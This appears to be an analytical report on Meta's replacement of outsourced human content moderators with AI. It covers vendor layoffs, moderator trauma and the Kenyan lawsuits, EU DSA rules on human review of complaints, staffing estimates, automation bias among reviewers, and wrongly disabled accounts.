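These announcements also explain little of the recent fall of about 1,800 in Meta's EU moderation staff. Covalen's April cuts account for at most about 200, and the Lisbon cuts came later. Most of the fall must have come from unannounced job losses or changes in who is counted. Vendors can let short contracts expire and leave posts empty when people resign, and Meta may have moved work to teams that it doesn't count in the EU report.

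The effect in Asia is much harder to measure. Genpact, Concentrix and Teleperformance run large outsourcing operations, but Meta doesn't publish vendor jobs by company or country, and a general decline in outsourcing can't be used to estimate them. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) describes automation starting to take over tasks in both countries but doesn't link this to Meta's moderation. Prior (2026), in the *Foreign Policy Journal*, reported that Meta had cut its outsourcing to the Indian company Wipro by at least 25% because of AI, but that contract was for IT services, not content moderation.

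Jobs lost to AI, jobs moved abroad and ended contracts can overlap, because Meta may end a contract in order to use AI or a cheaper site. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, an article from the French news site Mediapart, argues that platforms are both betting on AI and moving some of the work to lower-cost countries. The number of human decisions in each language would help distinguish replacement by AI from relocation. For example, the number in Portuguese would stay about the same if Meta moved review from Lisbon to Brazil, but would drop if AI replaced the reviewers.

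So far there is strong evidence of contracts ending and moderate evidence of relocation, but no well-documented link between any single vendor's cuts and AI taking over the review of posts. That may partly reflect what companies choose to disclose. The Financial Times reported that language models had taken over half of Meta's review requests, so some reviewers probably did lose their jobs to AI, though nobody can yet identify which ones.

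### The harm done by the work

Some of this work is dreadful, so losing it isn't purely a loss. AP reported that former Facebook moderators in Nairobi described watching videos of child abuse and killings for hours on end. One said in court papers that one of the first videos he reviewed showed Boko Haram militants killing five bound men. He carried on because he did not want to lose a job he had just started. If a machine can review such material as well as a person, there is a strong case for using the machine instead.

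It is less certain how common lasting harm is among reviewers. The Guardian's *Kenyan outsourcing company for Meta sacks workers* (2026) reports that a 2024 lawsuit alleged severe post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety among 140 people who had moderated for Meta at Sama. These people were claimants, not a random sample of moderators, so the number can't be turned into a rate. Some may also have had other causes of distress, including the layoffs themselves. But the allegation is specific and fits the material these people had to watch, and 140 is a lot of cases from one vendor's operation.

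Sama told AP that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Meta said it required contractors to pay above the industry standard and to have trained practitioners on site. But 185 moderators allege in a court case that they had no dedicated psychiatrists and earned about $2.20 an hour, compared with $18 to $20 in other countries (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). The companies deny the claims.

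Automation would reduce the total amount of graphic material that reviewers see, but could increase the amount each remaining reviewer sees. Suppose 100 reviewers each check 400 posts a day, of which 20 are graphic. Together they see 2,000 graphic posts a day. If AI takes over 90% of the posts, and 800 of the 4,000 that remain are graphic, total exposure falls by 60%. But ten reviewers can now do the work, and each sees 80 graphic posts a day instead of 20. The benefit depends on whether Meta gives those ten people shorter shifts, more breaks and better care.

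Some of the exposure to abusive material also moves from moderators to annotators, who label it and write abusive prompts to train and test the models. Nick Bennett, a Covalen annotator, told WIRED that he and his colleagues once had to spend days "pretending to be suicidal or a pedophile". In the new Kenyan lawsuit that Muthoni describes, one of the 30 claimants, whose job was to label images and audio, similarly says that his tasks were all sexual from his first day.

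Workers usually reply to the argument about harm by saying that it's a poor justification for leaving them with little or no money. A former moderator with trauma still has it after the job ends, and may have lost both an income and access to the employer's counselling. RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin* reported that Fionnuala Ní Bhrógáin, the CWU's head of organising, said outsourced workers could not go on being "the shock absorbers for the AI transition". One can accept that machines should review the worst material and also think that the people who have reviewed it for years should get proper notice, severance and treatment.

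Workers in Nairobi got especially short notice. The Oversight Lab, an African organisation that campaigns on technology and is advising the workers, said Sama gave them six days. One claimant in the new lawsuit says he lost his job on 30 April, two weeks after Sama's announcement. Either way, the workers had little time to find other jobs in a crowded market.

For *Life After Meta* (2026), WageIndicator surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers, including some who had not worked for Meta. Men had earned an average of about 26,100 shillings (around $200) in the previous month from their main employer or platform, and women about 21,800. Six in ten found the work mentally exhausting, and nine in ten were worried about their future. The survey may overstate the general level of worry because the sample was small and voluntary, and WageIndicator ran it with a workers' association during the layoffs. Still,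 the combination of exhaustion and fear of losing the job is a good reason not to treat automation simply as a relief for workers.

### The Kenyan court cases

The main lawsuits over harm to Meta's moderators are in Kenya, where no court has ruled on their merits after more than four years. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over working conditions. He also alleged union-busting, according to coverage collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In March 2023 another 43 moderators sued over their dismissal, and the group soon grew to about 185.

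In mid-2023 the labour court suspended the dismissals. It also ordered Meta and Sama to provide psychological care and rejected Meta's argument that it could not be sued in Kenya because it had no business there and was not the direct employer, according to Africanews' *Kenya Meta and content moderators to negotiate out of court settlement* (2023). The two sides then tried mediation, which collapsed in October 2023 because the moderators considered the companies' offer too low, according to DW's *Kenya* (2023). That December a judge found that Meta had not deliberately defied the court when it failed to pay the workers.

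Meta lost an appeal over jurisdiction in September 2024, which allowed the moderators' $1.6 billion claim to go ahead, AP reported. A further postponement in February 2026 angered petitioners. Naftali Wambalo said the delays were worsening the psychological harm, and Kiana Monique Arendse said the long case had made it harder for her to find work, according to allAfrica.

On 22 April 2026 the labour court ordered Meta director Laura O'Hanlon and several witnesses for Sama to appear for cross-examination. In a sworn statement submitted as evidence for Meta, O'Hanlon said the company had no part in hiring or dismissing moderators, which the petitioners say is misleading. The judge also refused to dismiss Motaung's amended petition, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The combined case, now brought by Motaung and 187 moderators,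 was then waiting for a hearing date. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) reported that in November The Oversight Lab was still calling for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing firms.

In August, the 30 annotators filed their separate claim for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million). They also want the court to void the non-disclosure agreements that Sama had them sign. Much of what outsiders know about the work comes from people who risked breaking these agreements.

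### Who is responsible?

Meta has responded to the workers' claims in Dublin, Barcelona and Nairobi in much the same way, by saying that it was a customer and not their employer. Its spokesperson told WIRED that the Dublin protesters were not Meta employees and that staffing decisions were up to Covalen. In Barcelona, Meta's lawyer called its relationship with Telus "purely commercial".

This may well be correct under employment law. The vendor signs the employment contract, so it owes the wages, notice and redundancy pay. A customer doesn't normally owe severance to its supplier's staff when it stops buying the supplier's services.

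But Meta controlled much more than an ordinary customer would. It wrote the rules, decided how much work there was and, by its own account, set standards for pay and care. In Dublin the staff worked in a Meta building, and the cooldown let Meta limit whom its other vendors could hire. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that the Kenyan moderators argue Meta is responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. In Spain, FIST makes a related argument that Meta and Telus formed a "corporate network".

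The split gives each company a reason to leave the cost to the other. Covalen can say it had to cut jobs because demand fell, and Meta can say Covalen chose how to treat its staff. Both may be true, but a worker with eighteen months' service still gets nothing. The CWU asked what compensation Covalen receives from Meta when a contract shrinks. The answer would help a lot in assigning responsibility. If Meta pays a substantial exit fee, Covalen has money it could pass on. If Meta pays none, it has avoided a cost it would have had to bear for its own employees.

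In the opinion piece *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) argues that Kenya's government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. The piece discusses a separate case about hate speech during the war in Ethiopia, which the High Court accepted because Facebook content was being reviewed in Nairobi when the petitioners filed it. If other courts follow this reasoning, a company that replaces local reviewers with software run from elsewhere may become harder to sue in the countries where its users live.

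TikTok's cuts in Dublin offer a comparison because the people affected work for the platform itself, which is clearly responsible for their redundancy pay. On 1 July 2026 the company announced plans to cut 667 posts in Ireland, mostly in the division that handles moderation and safety. It had already cut about 750 moderation jobs in London, the Netherlands and Germany, according to Israel. Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) notes that TikTok referred to AI and automation as part of the plan, so the link to AI is more explicit than at any of Meta's vendors. TikTok also created 320 new posts, reducing the expected net loss to about 300, and offered a lump sum that included a month's pay for each year of service, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). On a €32,000 salary, someone with three years' service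 would get at least €8,000, nearly twice Covalen's offer.

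## Which review decisions do people keep?

Meta has said that people will make "the most complex, high‑impact decisions", but it has not promised that a person will decide any particular type of case. In its March 2026 announcement, Meta assigned AI to work such as reviewing repetitive graphic content, drug sales and scams, while experts would design, train, oversee and evaluate the systems. Meta wrote that people would "play a key role in how we make" its riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

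Under that wording, the person playing a key role could be a reviewer who reads each appeal or a manager who decides when software may reject appeals that nobody has read. Meta also did not mention appeals over individual posts, which it may consider routine enough for AI.

How much review work people keep depends on what Meta meant. In the first half of 2025, Facebook users in the EU filed 3.8 million complaints about terminated accounts and 2.25 million about removed posts. Meta restored 861,537 of the accounts. Having people read every account appeal would mean keeping a large human operation, but if they only supervise, Meta could automate nearly all of this work and still keep its word.

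Meta's two categories also overlap. Meta wants AI to review graphic content, while people are supposed to keep a key role in reports to law enforcement. Images of child abuse are graphic content that also leads to such reports.

### The tasks that remain

Writing rules is the task Meta's own staff are most likely to keep. In its March integrity report, Meta said it would remove content about Antifa and the conspiracy movement QAnon when it appeared with "content-level threat signals". Someone has to decide whether a gun emoji is such a signal, write that down and test how the model applies it. There is plenty of this work, since an appendix to Meta's report on the Oversight Board for the second half of 2025 lists 34 of the Board's policy recommendations as in progress.

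People who label test samples must apply a rule precisely and in the same way as their colleagues. Vendors' annotators have done much of Meta's labelling. But the harder samples are probably moving to employees, because Meta compares its new systems with its most experienced reviewers and vendors have been cutting annotators.

People also check the AI after launch. If the number of appeals or their success rate looks abnormal, engineers may investigate. According to the 2025 DSA report for Facebook, Meta then either sends a sample of the tool's recent decisions to human labellers or withdraws the tool if it is clearly broken. Employees probably run these investigations, and vendor staff probably do some of the labelling.

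This warning system is less reliable if a model similar to the first one decides the appeals, because it will tend to repeat the first model's mistakes. Fewer appeals will then succeed, and a faulty tool will seem to work well. This is a good reason to have people decide at least a random share of appeals, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

Judging satire, reclaimed slurs and local political insults takes someone who knows the language and the people involved. Vendor reviewers have done most of this work. Harrison Dupré relayed one employee's comment to the Guardian that Meta was trying to "gut" the reviewers it needs for nuanced decisions, though Meta rejects the claim that its moderation is dysfunctional. Reviewers can help only with cases that reach them, and a model that misclassifies a joke with high confidence will not refer it to them.

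In a crisis, AI can add capacity in a language much faster than a vendor can hire. But in the first days of a war or riot, there are few labelled examples of new slogans, and people have to work out what the slogans mean and whether the rules need to change. Employees would make those decisions, relying on local reviewers to explain what they are seeing. The large vendor workforce that Meta has used as a reserve to move between countries is shrinking.

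Reviewing legal complaints is a separate job. Facebook users in the EU submitted about 654,000 notices of illegal content in the first half of 2025, or 3,600 a day. Reviewers check each post against Meta's rules first and then, if it passes, against national law. People who handle defamation get special training. Of 189,747 defamation notices, 29,978 led to removal under Meta's rules and only 358 to a restriction because the content was allegedly illegal. Meta does not disclose who employs these reviewers. National authorities issued only 1,965 orders to act against content in six months, so employees could easily examine each one.

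Threats to life are probably the clearest case for a human decision. If someone writes that they will kill themselves tonight, a person has to judge whether they mean it, find out where they are and decide whether to contact the police. A mistake can leave someone to die or send armed officers to the home of someone who was joking. Software can find such posts and put them first in the queue. A vendor's reviewer may well be the first person to see one, but a Meta employee is more likely to disclose the user's details to the police.

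Appeals and child-safety reports account for far more cases, and the law has more to say about both.

### What EU law requires for complaints

Article 20(6) of the DSA requires platforms to decide complaints about their decisions under the supervision of "appropriately qualified" staff and "not solely on the basis of ...", according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. This applies to complaints about removals, demotions and account closures, and to complaints from users whose reports led to no action. It does not apply to the first decision, so Meta can automate that completely.

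Lawyers can read Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act in two ways, the stricter of which requires a person to take part in deciding each complaint. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a written question to the European Commission published by the European Parliament, treats the article as a ban on deciding complaints by automated means alone.

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman defend a looser reading in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024). They cite recital 58, in the law's explanatory preamble, which says that complaint-handling systems must be "subject to human review where automated means are used". In their view, this refers to the system as a whole, so qualified staff could supervise it without looking at every case.

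The strict reading fits the article's wording better. "Not solely" describes how platforms take "the decisions", meaning the ones they must send to each person who complains. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. However, a platform could satisfy the strict reading by having a tired reviewer click "confirm" every few seconds, and Griffin and Stallman are right that this would do users little good.

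Human review of every contested decision looks practical for Facebook in the EU, although they also argue that it is impractical. Meta's tables for the first half of 2025 list about 9.5 million complaints of all kinds, or about 52,000 a day. This excludes advertisers' complaints, which Meta counts together with Instagram's. At two minutes each, a reviewer could decide 200 complaints in a shift, so Meta would need about 260 reviewers on duty each day, or roughly 370 on staff to cover weekends. At six minutes each, it would need about 1,100 on staff. Meta had about 5,900 EU moderation staff at the last count.

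Griffin and Stallman make a stronger argument about quality, proposing that a smaller, better-paid group of experts review representative samples of decisions and use what they find to correct the system. This could fix a fault affecting thousands of users, whereas reversing one bad decision helps one person. But it would not restore the account of someone whose case was outside the sample, so a platform would need to reopen similar cases once it found a fault.

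Griffin and Stallman do want people who lose a whole account to have a human they can communicate with, with possible exceptions for spam and duplicate accounts. Those exceptions could be very large. About 2.84 million of the 3.8 million account complaints on Facebook in the EU concerned "account integrity", Meta's category for nearly all the accounts it terminates. Meta restored 556,764 of these accounts, about one for every five complaints. Some may have been fake accounts restored by mistake, but denying everyone in this category a human hearing would probably exclude hundreds of thousands of real people.

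The European Commission has not settled which reading applies to Meta. On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's commitments on reporting and complaints binding, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out. Users who challenge a decision will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files as evidence, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* for the German news site netzpolitik.org.

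Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, has asked Meta to explain who will check this evidence and what part automation will play. The answer also matters for staffing, because reading an explanation and three documents takes a reviewer longer than glancing at a photo. Ströbele Romero found no other open DSA case on Meta's moderation or complaint routes, so a ruling on whether Meta needs a person for each complaint does not seem close.

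### Counting the moderators

Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report how many people they assign to moderation in each official EU language, along with their qualifications, training and support, but it sets no minimum. Meta could reduce its Danish team to one person and still comply, as long as it reported the number.

Meta counted 7,932 moderators for the official EU languages in August 2025. If it has counted the same way since, later figures in Social Media Today imply that the number fell by 3% by March 2026 and then by another 23%, to about 5,900.

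The August 2025 report is the most recent with a usable breakdown by language. The table compares some of its reviewer counts with monthly Facebook users in the countries where each language is the main one spoken. The reviewers also cover Instagram, so the real ratios are worse.

| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 million | 41,000 |
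| German (Germany and Austria) | 635 | 37.1 million | 58,000 |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 106,000 |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 181,000 |
| Danish | 23 | 4.4 million | 191,000 |
| Lithuanian | 11 | 2.2 million | 200,000 |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 367,000 |

A Croatian user had about nine times as much reviewer time as a Latvian one. The number of users explains only part of this gap, since Polish has far more users than Croatian but much thinner coverage. Three Latvian reviewers on 40-hour weeks can cover at most 120 of the week's 168 hours, which leaves at least 48 hours with no Latvian reviewer on duty, although Meta states that its global team works around the clock.

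The Spanish and Portuguese teams are large, but they also serve Latin America. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares reviewer counts on six platforms with estimates of how much people post in each language. It finds that Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic get far fewer moderators per unit of content than English.

If Meta reads Article 20(6) strictly, these numbers limit how many moderators it can cut. For example, someone who understands Latvian has to take part in deciding a Latvian complaint about a political joke, unless Meta thinks a reviewer working from a machine translation is "appropriately qualified".

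### Why it matters who opened the file

In the United States, a person's involvement in a review can affect whether the police may look at evidence of child abuse. US companies that find apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent NCMEC more than 2.6 million reports. More than 2 million were about photos or videos, and over 660,000 were about inappropriate interactions with children, such as an adult trying to meet a child.

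The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before they search someone's private files. It does not restrict private companies. If a company's employee has already opened a file, the police can usually open the same file without a warrant, because they learn nothing the company had not already seen. Courts call this the private search doctrine. They disagree about whether it applies when only software has examined the file.

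*United States v. Wilson* (2021) concerned four images attached to a man's emails. Google's software had matched their hashes, or digital fingerprints, to those of images that its staff had earlier classified as child abuse. Nobody at Google opened Wilson's copies before the company reported them, and an investigator in San Diego then viewed them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, threw out the conviction. It held that the viewing was an unlawful search because the investigator saw what was in the pictures, while Google's report had given only a general label.

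The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had ruled differently in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and *United States v. Miller* (2020). They allowed police to open files without a warrant when software had matched them by hash, reasoning that a match made the contents close to certain. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth that police needed a warrant, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

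All four cases involved copies of known images. An AI model can also flag a new image that no company employee has seen. The argument that succeeded in *Reddick* and *Miller* is much weaker there, because the model is making a prediction and could mistake a family's bath photo for abuse. This problem will come up more often as AI gets better at finding new abuse.

The police can still use a report that nobody at Meta has checked to apply for a warrant, and in an emergency they may not need one. But each application takes an officer's time, and there are millions of reports a year. NCMEC may not be able to help by opening the file first, because the Tenth Circuit treated it as part of the government in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016).

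Meta's March summary does not give the share of its reports in which a person had viewed the material. If each image report took one minute to view and each report of an inappropriate interaction took five, viewing everything at the volume of late 2025 would take about 88,000 hours a quarter, or the work of around 225 people for six hours a day. The harm to those people is a greater obstacle than the number needed. The case for sparing human reviewers is strongest for this content, but in much of the United States the law gives Meta a reason to keep showing it to them.

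Meta could have people view only new images and urgent cases, and leave known images to hash matching. Police in the Ninth and Second Circuits would then need a warrant to view the known images, but a match to a confirmed image should make one fairly easy to get.

### How many reviewers would be left?

Suppose a platform carries out 1,000,000 reviews a day and AI handles 90% of them. Suppose also that a reviewer spends two minutes on each case and decides 200 in a shift. This pace is an assumption because Meta does not publish its reviewers' pace.

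People then handle 100,000 first reviews, which takes 500 reviewers. Unless the platform automates appeals, they also handle appeals against all million decisions. Meta's EU figures for Facebook in the first half of 2025 suggest two realistic appeal rates, 3.5 complaints for every 100 terminated accounts and 9.5 for every 100 removed posts.

| | 3.5% appeal | 9.5% appeal |
|---|---|---|
| First reviews by people | 100,000 | 100,000 |
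| Appeals | 35,000 | 95,000 |
| Reviewers needed for first reviews | 500 | 500 |
| Reviewers needed for appeals | 175 | 475 |
| Total reviewers on shift | 675 | 975 |
| Total before AI took over 90% | 5,175 | 5,475 |

The workforce falls by 87% at the lower appeal rate and by 82% at the higher one. At the higher rate, appeals make up almost half of the remaining work, so automating them too would let the platform cut its remaining staff by almost half. Meta's silence about ordinary post appeals therefore matters a lot for jobs as well as for users.

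The example probably overstates the number of appeals, because many reviews leave the post up and fewer people contest those decisions. It also assumes that users appeal AI decisions as often as they did human ones. They might appeal less if the AI made fewer mistakes, although some users may appeal more because they distrust a machine's decision.

The number of reviewers needed depends more on the time allowed for each case than on the appeal rate. If the harder cases that AI leaves to people take six minutes instead of two, the platform needs 2,025 reviewers (39% of the original workforce) at the lower appeal rate and 2,925 (53%) at the higher one. A company that automates 90% of its reviews and cuts 90% of its reviewers therefore leaves the remaining people far too little time for difficult cases.

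### Is the remaining review meaningful?

People who check a machine's decisions sometimes defer to it instead of judging independently, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Griffin and Stallman warn that heavier workloads would lead moderators to rubber-stamp more automated decisions.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to less than half. Moderators may feel more confident about an insult in their own language than a trainee does about a shadow on a scan, but they usually have much less training than radiologists, so there is little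 reason to expect them to be immune to the same bias.

An ordinary accuracy score would not reveal that a reviewer was approving removals without looking. Meta put its precision on Facebook at around 91% in mid-2026, so a reviewer who approved every removal in a random sample would be right about 91% of the time. A better test is to put known mistakes into the queue and count how many the reviewer reverses. If 90 of 1,000 removals are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes restores 72 posts, while one who has learned to trust the machine and catches 30% restores 27, a difference that a staffing report would not show.

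In the first half of 2025, Meta's median time to decide a complaint from the affected user on Facebook or Instagram was 0.9 hours, including any time in a queue. For notices of illegal content on Facebook, which people review, it was 9.2 hours. The notices can involve legal questions, which would explain part of the gap, and a well-staffed queue can move quickly. Still, the speed suggests that software was already deciding a good share of the complaints. Meta could clear this up by publishing how long a person spent on each case, with zero for those that nobody opened.

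Users in the EU can take a dispute with Meta to an independent settlement body. In the same six months, these bodies sent Meta 491 decisions on Facebook cases and sided against the company in 295 of them, or 60%. Meta carried out the bodies' decisions in 32% of disputes. People who go to this much trouble tend to have strong cases, so the 60% rate is a poor guide to ordinary complaints. Still, the rulings show that Meta's own review process, whatever mix of people and software it used, left a fair number of contestable decisions in place.

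Giving AI the easy cases also lowers human reviewers' measured accuracy, even if they do the job as well as before. Suppose they are right on 98% of easy posts and 80% of hard ones, and nine posts in ten are easy. Their overall accuracy is about 96%, but it drops to 80% once AI takes all the easy posts. A manager who compared that 80% with the AI's average might conclude that the remaining reviewers should go too, but a fair comparison would have to use the same posts for both.

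The work may get harder to do well. As AI takes over ordinary posts, each remaining reviewer could see several times as much graphic material in a shift, and tired or distressed people make more mistakes. Reviewers who see only suspicious posts may also lose their sense of how people normally joke and argue. Giving them some ordinary posts each day would help with both problems but reduce the savings.

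Griffin and Stallman want reviewers to see what triggered the AI's decision, so that they can correct the system as well as the single case. That is sensible, but it could make automation bias worse, because a persuasive explanation makes it easier to agree with the AI. Having reviewers judge the post before they see the AI's verdict and explanation, and then record why they disagreed, could solve this. It would take longer than clicking "confirm", so it would work only if Meta allowed for the extra time when deciding how many reviewers to keep.

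## How have users been affected so far?

Meta disabled a number of accounts by mistake in 2026, and several of their owners could not get anyone at the company to help. It is hard to tell whether such mistakes have become more common, because Meta was already making them on a huge scale. There are also signs that users have benefited, mainly from better protection against scams and blackmail, though nearly all the evidence comes from Meta.

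### What employees told the Guardian

bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) summarises criticism of the AI rollout by unnamed Meta employees, which the Guardian published on 25 November 2026. The employees described "skeleton teams" in moderation, some of which the layoffs had cut by half or two-thirds. They said that the AI tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and quickly removed legitimate posts, and that affected users had few ways to appeal.

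Harrison Dupré relayed that one employee had repeatedly tried to reach certain teams about a problem, then discovered that the teams no longer existed. The newspaper also heard that getting help was "so much more difficult now", even for users who know someone at Meta.

Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone and that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are "baseless". It cited its own tests, in which AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, and said users can appeal. Some employees had raised a slightly different worry, that opaque AI systems can obscure contentious decisions. Denying bias doesn't really answer this, because if nobody can explain why a system removed a political post, Meta will also find it hard to show that politics played no part.

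Employees can reliably describe what they see directly, such as a team that has disappeared or a harmless post that came down, but they are much less reliable on how often mistakes happen. Staff who handle escalated cases see mostly mistakes, and employees who dislike the change are more likely to talk to a reporter. Because the employees are unnamed, readers can't tell which teams or languages they know about. Their accounts resemble what insiders told the Financial Times in June, which makes them more credible, but some of the same people may have spoken to both newspapers.

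Meta and its employees could both be right, because the AI could make fewer mistakes while more users end up with wrong decisions. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes and Meta corrects half of them on appeal, which leaves 50 users with a wrong decision. If the AI performs as Meta claims and makes only 87 mistakes, but smaller teams correct just 30% of them, about 61 users are left with one.

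### Repro Uncensored's counts

Repro Uncensored, a group that documents online censorship, particularly of information about reproductive rights, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025, or about 18 a month. It recorded 657 in the first six months of 2026, or about 110 a month.

People submit cases through an online form, and Repro Uncensored describes its published list as a selection rather than a full record. The group counts each account on each platform separately, so three accounts each banned from Instagram, Facebook and Threads add nine cases to the total.

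The number of reports can't be used to calculate an error rate without knowing how many accounts Meta disabled in total and how many of those had broken no rule. It also depends heavily on how many people have heard of the form. Facebook users in the EU alone filed 3.8 million complaints about terminated accounts in the first half of 2025, so 657 cases worldwide must be a tiny fraction of the people affected. If one affected user in 10,000 reported a case in 2025 and six in 10,000 did so in 2026, the count would rise sixfold without any change in Meta's behaviour. Wrongful bans could likewise double with little change in the count.

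The cases also have different causes. In late August 2026 Repro Uncensored began documenting around 100 cases involving Albanian activists, journalists and news organisations during protests over a luxury coastal development. The group's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution* found that most of the cases confirmed by then appeared to involve coordinated copyright complaints. One person who filed such complaints admitted receiving $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down several accounts. These cases came too late to be among the 657, but they show that an account can be removed without any AI misclassifying a post. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the group, blames Meta's systems for carrying out such removals automatically. Her criticism of automation is fair, but a model that was better at judging hate speech would not fix this problem.

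Other tallies have similar limits. The Express Tribune's *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026) gives 3,520 cases of suspended accounts, reduced visibility and restricted content on Facebook and Instagram. That total counts a lost account the same as a post with fewer viewers, though losing an account is much worse for the user.

*Shrinking reach, silent bans* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that the Software Freedom Law Centre counted 174 posts and 59 accounts restricted on Instagram in India in the first 29 days of October 2026. The centre had counted 51 restricted posts across Instagram, Facebook and X in all of July. Raghav Trivedi, a journalist with 772,000 followers, told Mehrotra that Instagram blocked his videos in India within about half an hour of each upload.

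Viewers outside India could presumably still watch them, which makes a moderation error less likely. A post that breaks the Community Standards normally comes down everywhere, while a block in one country usually reflects local law. Meta counts these legal restrictions separately and reported more than 27 million of them worldwide in the second half of 2025. The October wave also coincided with protests against India's chief election commissioner. Government pressure is therefore at least as plausible a cause as AI, though affected users say they get little explanation.

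### Wrongly disabled accounts

Meta reversed several of its own decisions in 2026, and these reversals are better evidence of mistakes than reports to a campaign group. In September it restored the Instagram accounts of LGBTQ+ venues, publications and community figures after a series of suspensions (Wells, 2026, *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions*). In October it apologised for suspending the account of No Kings, an American protest movement against Donald Trump.

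The New York Times described several more cases in July. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells the case of Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. In March, Meta told her that it had flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts, which had nearly a million followers, for deletion because of fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her that she could not ask for another review.

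Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken control of them. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened. If the hackers posted the material, Meta may have judged the content correctly but punished the wrong person. Meta's new systems might help in such cases, since one of the examples Meta gave in March was detecting a takeover from unusual account activity.

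Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told the newspaper that older tools had banned all five of the accounts it asked about. If so, these cases are not evidence against the new systems and could even support replacing the old ones faster. But his answer, as Constantin reports it, covers only the bans, not the appeals. Hanson also complained that an automated process had rejected her appeal, and Meta has not said which system that was.

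Users in Germany have reported similar problems. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, found in May that Meta had blocked the Instagram accounts of his podcast and of an equipment rental service for queer and trans artists. Meta had removed the Facebook account linked to both. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the email Soza Martínez received gave no specific reason. When he followed the link to appeal, he saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he had not submitted any.

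The Hamburg art platform PRAZZLE Arts also lost its Instagram page, along with the work of thousands of artists, according to its founder, Ann Austin. She paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises access to human support staff, only to get help. She spoke to a person once, but they could not help. Some festivals she worked with stopped replying.

The DSA requires a "clear and specific" statement of reasons for such decisions, and Meta says it provides one. Meta did not answer when Ströbele Romero asked whether it guarantees human oversight of appeals, and how an appeal can work if the system that made the first decision also reviews the appeal.

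More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Many users were already being wrongly banned before the AI plan, and Meta restored 861,537 Facebook accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025. The stories from 2026 show that wrongful bans continue and how they harm people, but they can't show that the problem has grown.

EU users can take disputes to independent bodies such as User Rights in Berlin, usually for a small fee, because the platform pays most of the cost. But these bodies' decisions do not bind the platform, according to InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026). They decided 60% of Facebook cases against Meta, but those cases date from early 2025, before the change. Americans such as Rodney have no equivalent body.

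Some users have gone to court, including the artist Emma Shapiro, who started a legal case in July over her deleted Instagram account (Dawson, 2026, *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account*). Her claim covers the loss of her artistic archive, audience and professional visibility. Meta can undo most of the harm of wrongly removing a post by restoring it, but a business that gets its account back after six months may have lost its customers permanently.

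In a separate failure in 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to breach Instagram accounts (about 20,000 by one count, 34,000 according to Constantin). The assistant handles account support, so the breach is not evidence of how well AI reviews content.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

The Oversight Board has handled individual posts since 2020, and on 4 June 2026 it published its first decision on a disabled account, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Meta had referred the case, which concerned an Instagram account with 70,000 followers that Meta had permanently disabled after its user threatened a journalist. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised how Meta disables accounts in general.

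The Oversight Board's main complaint was about transparency and consistency. Its *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* describes a "two-system" approach to disabling accounts, one of which is "one and done". Users who don't know which system applies to them can't tell whether their next mistake will lead to a warning or a disabled account.

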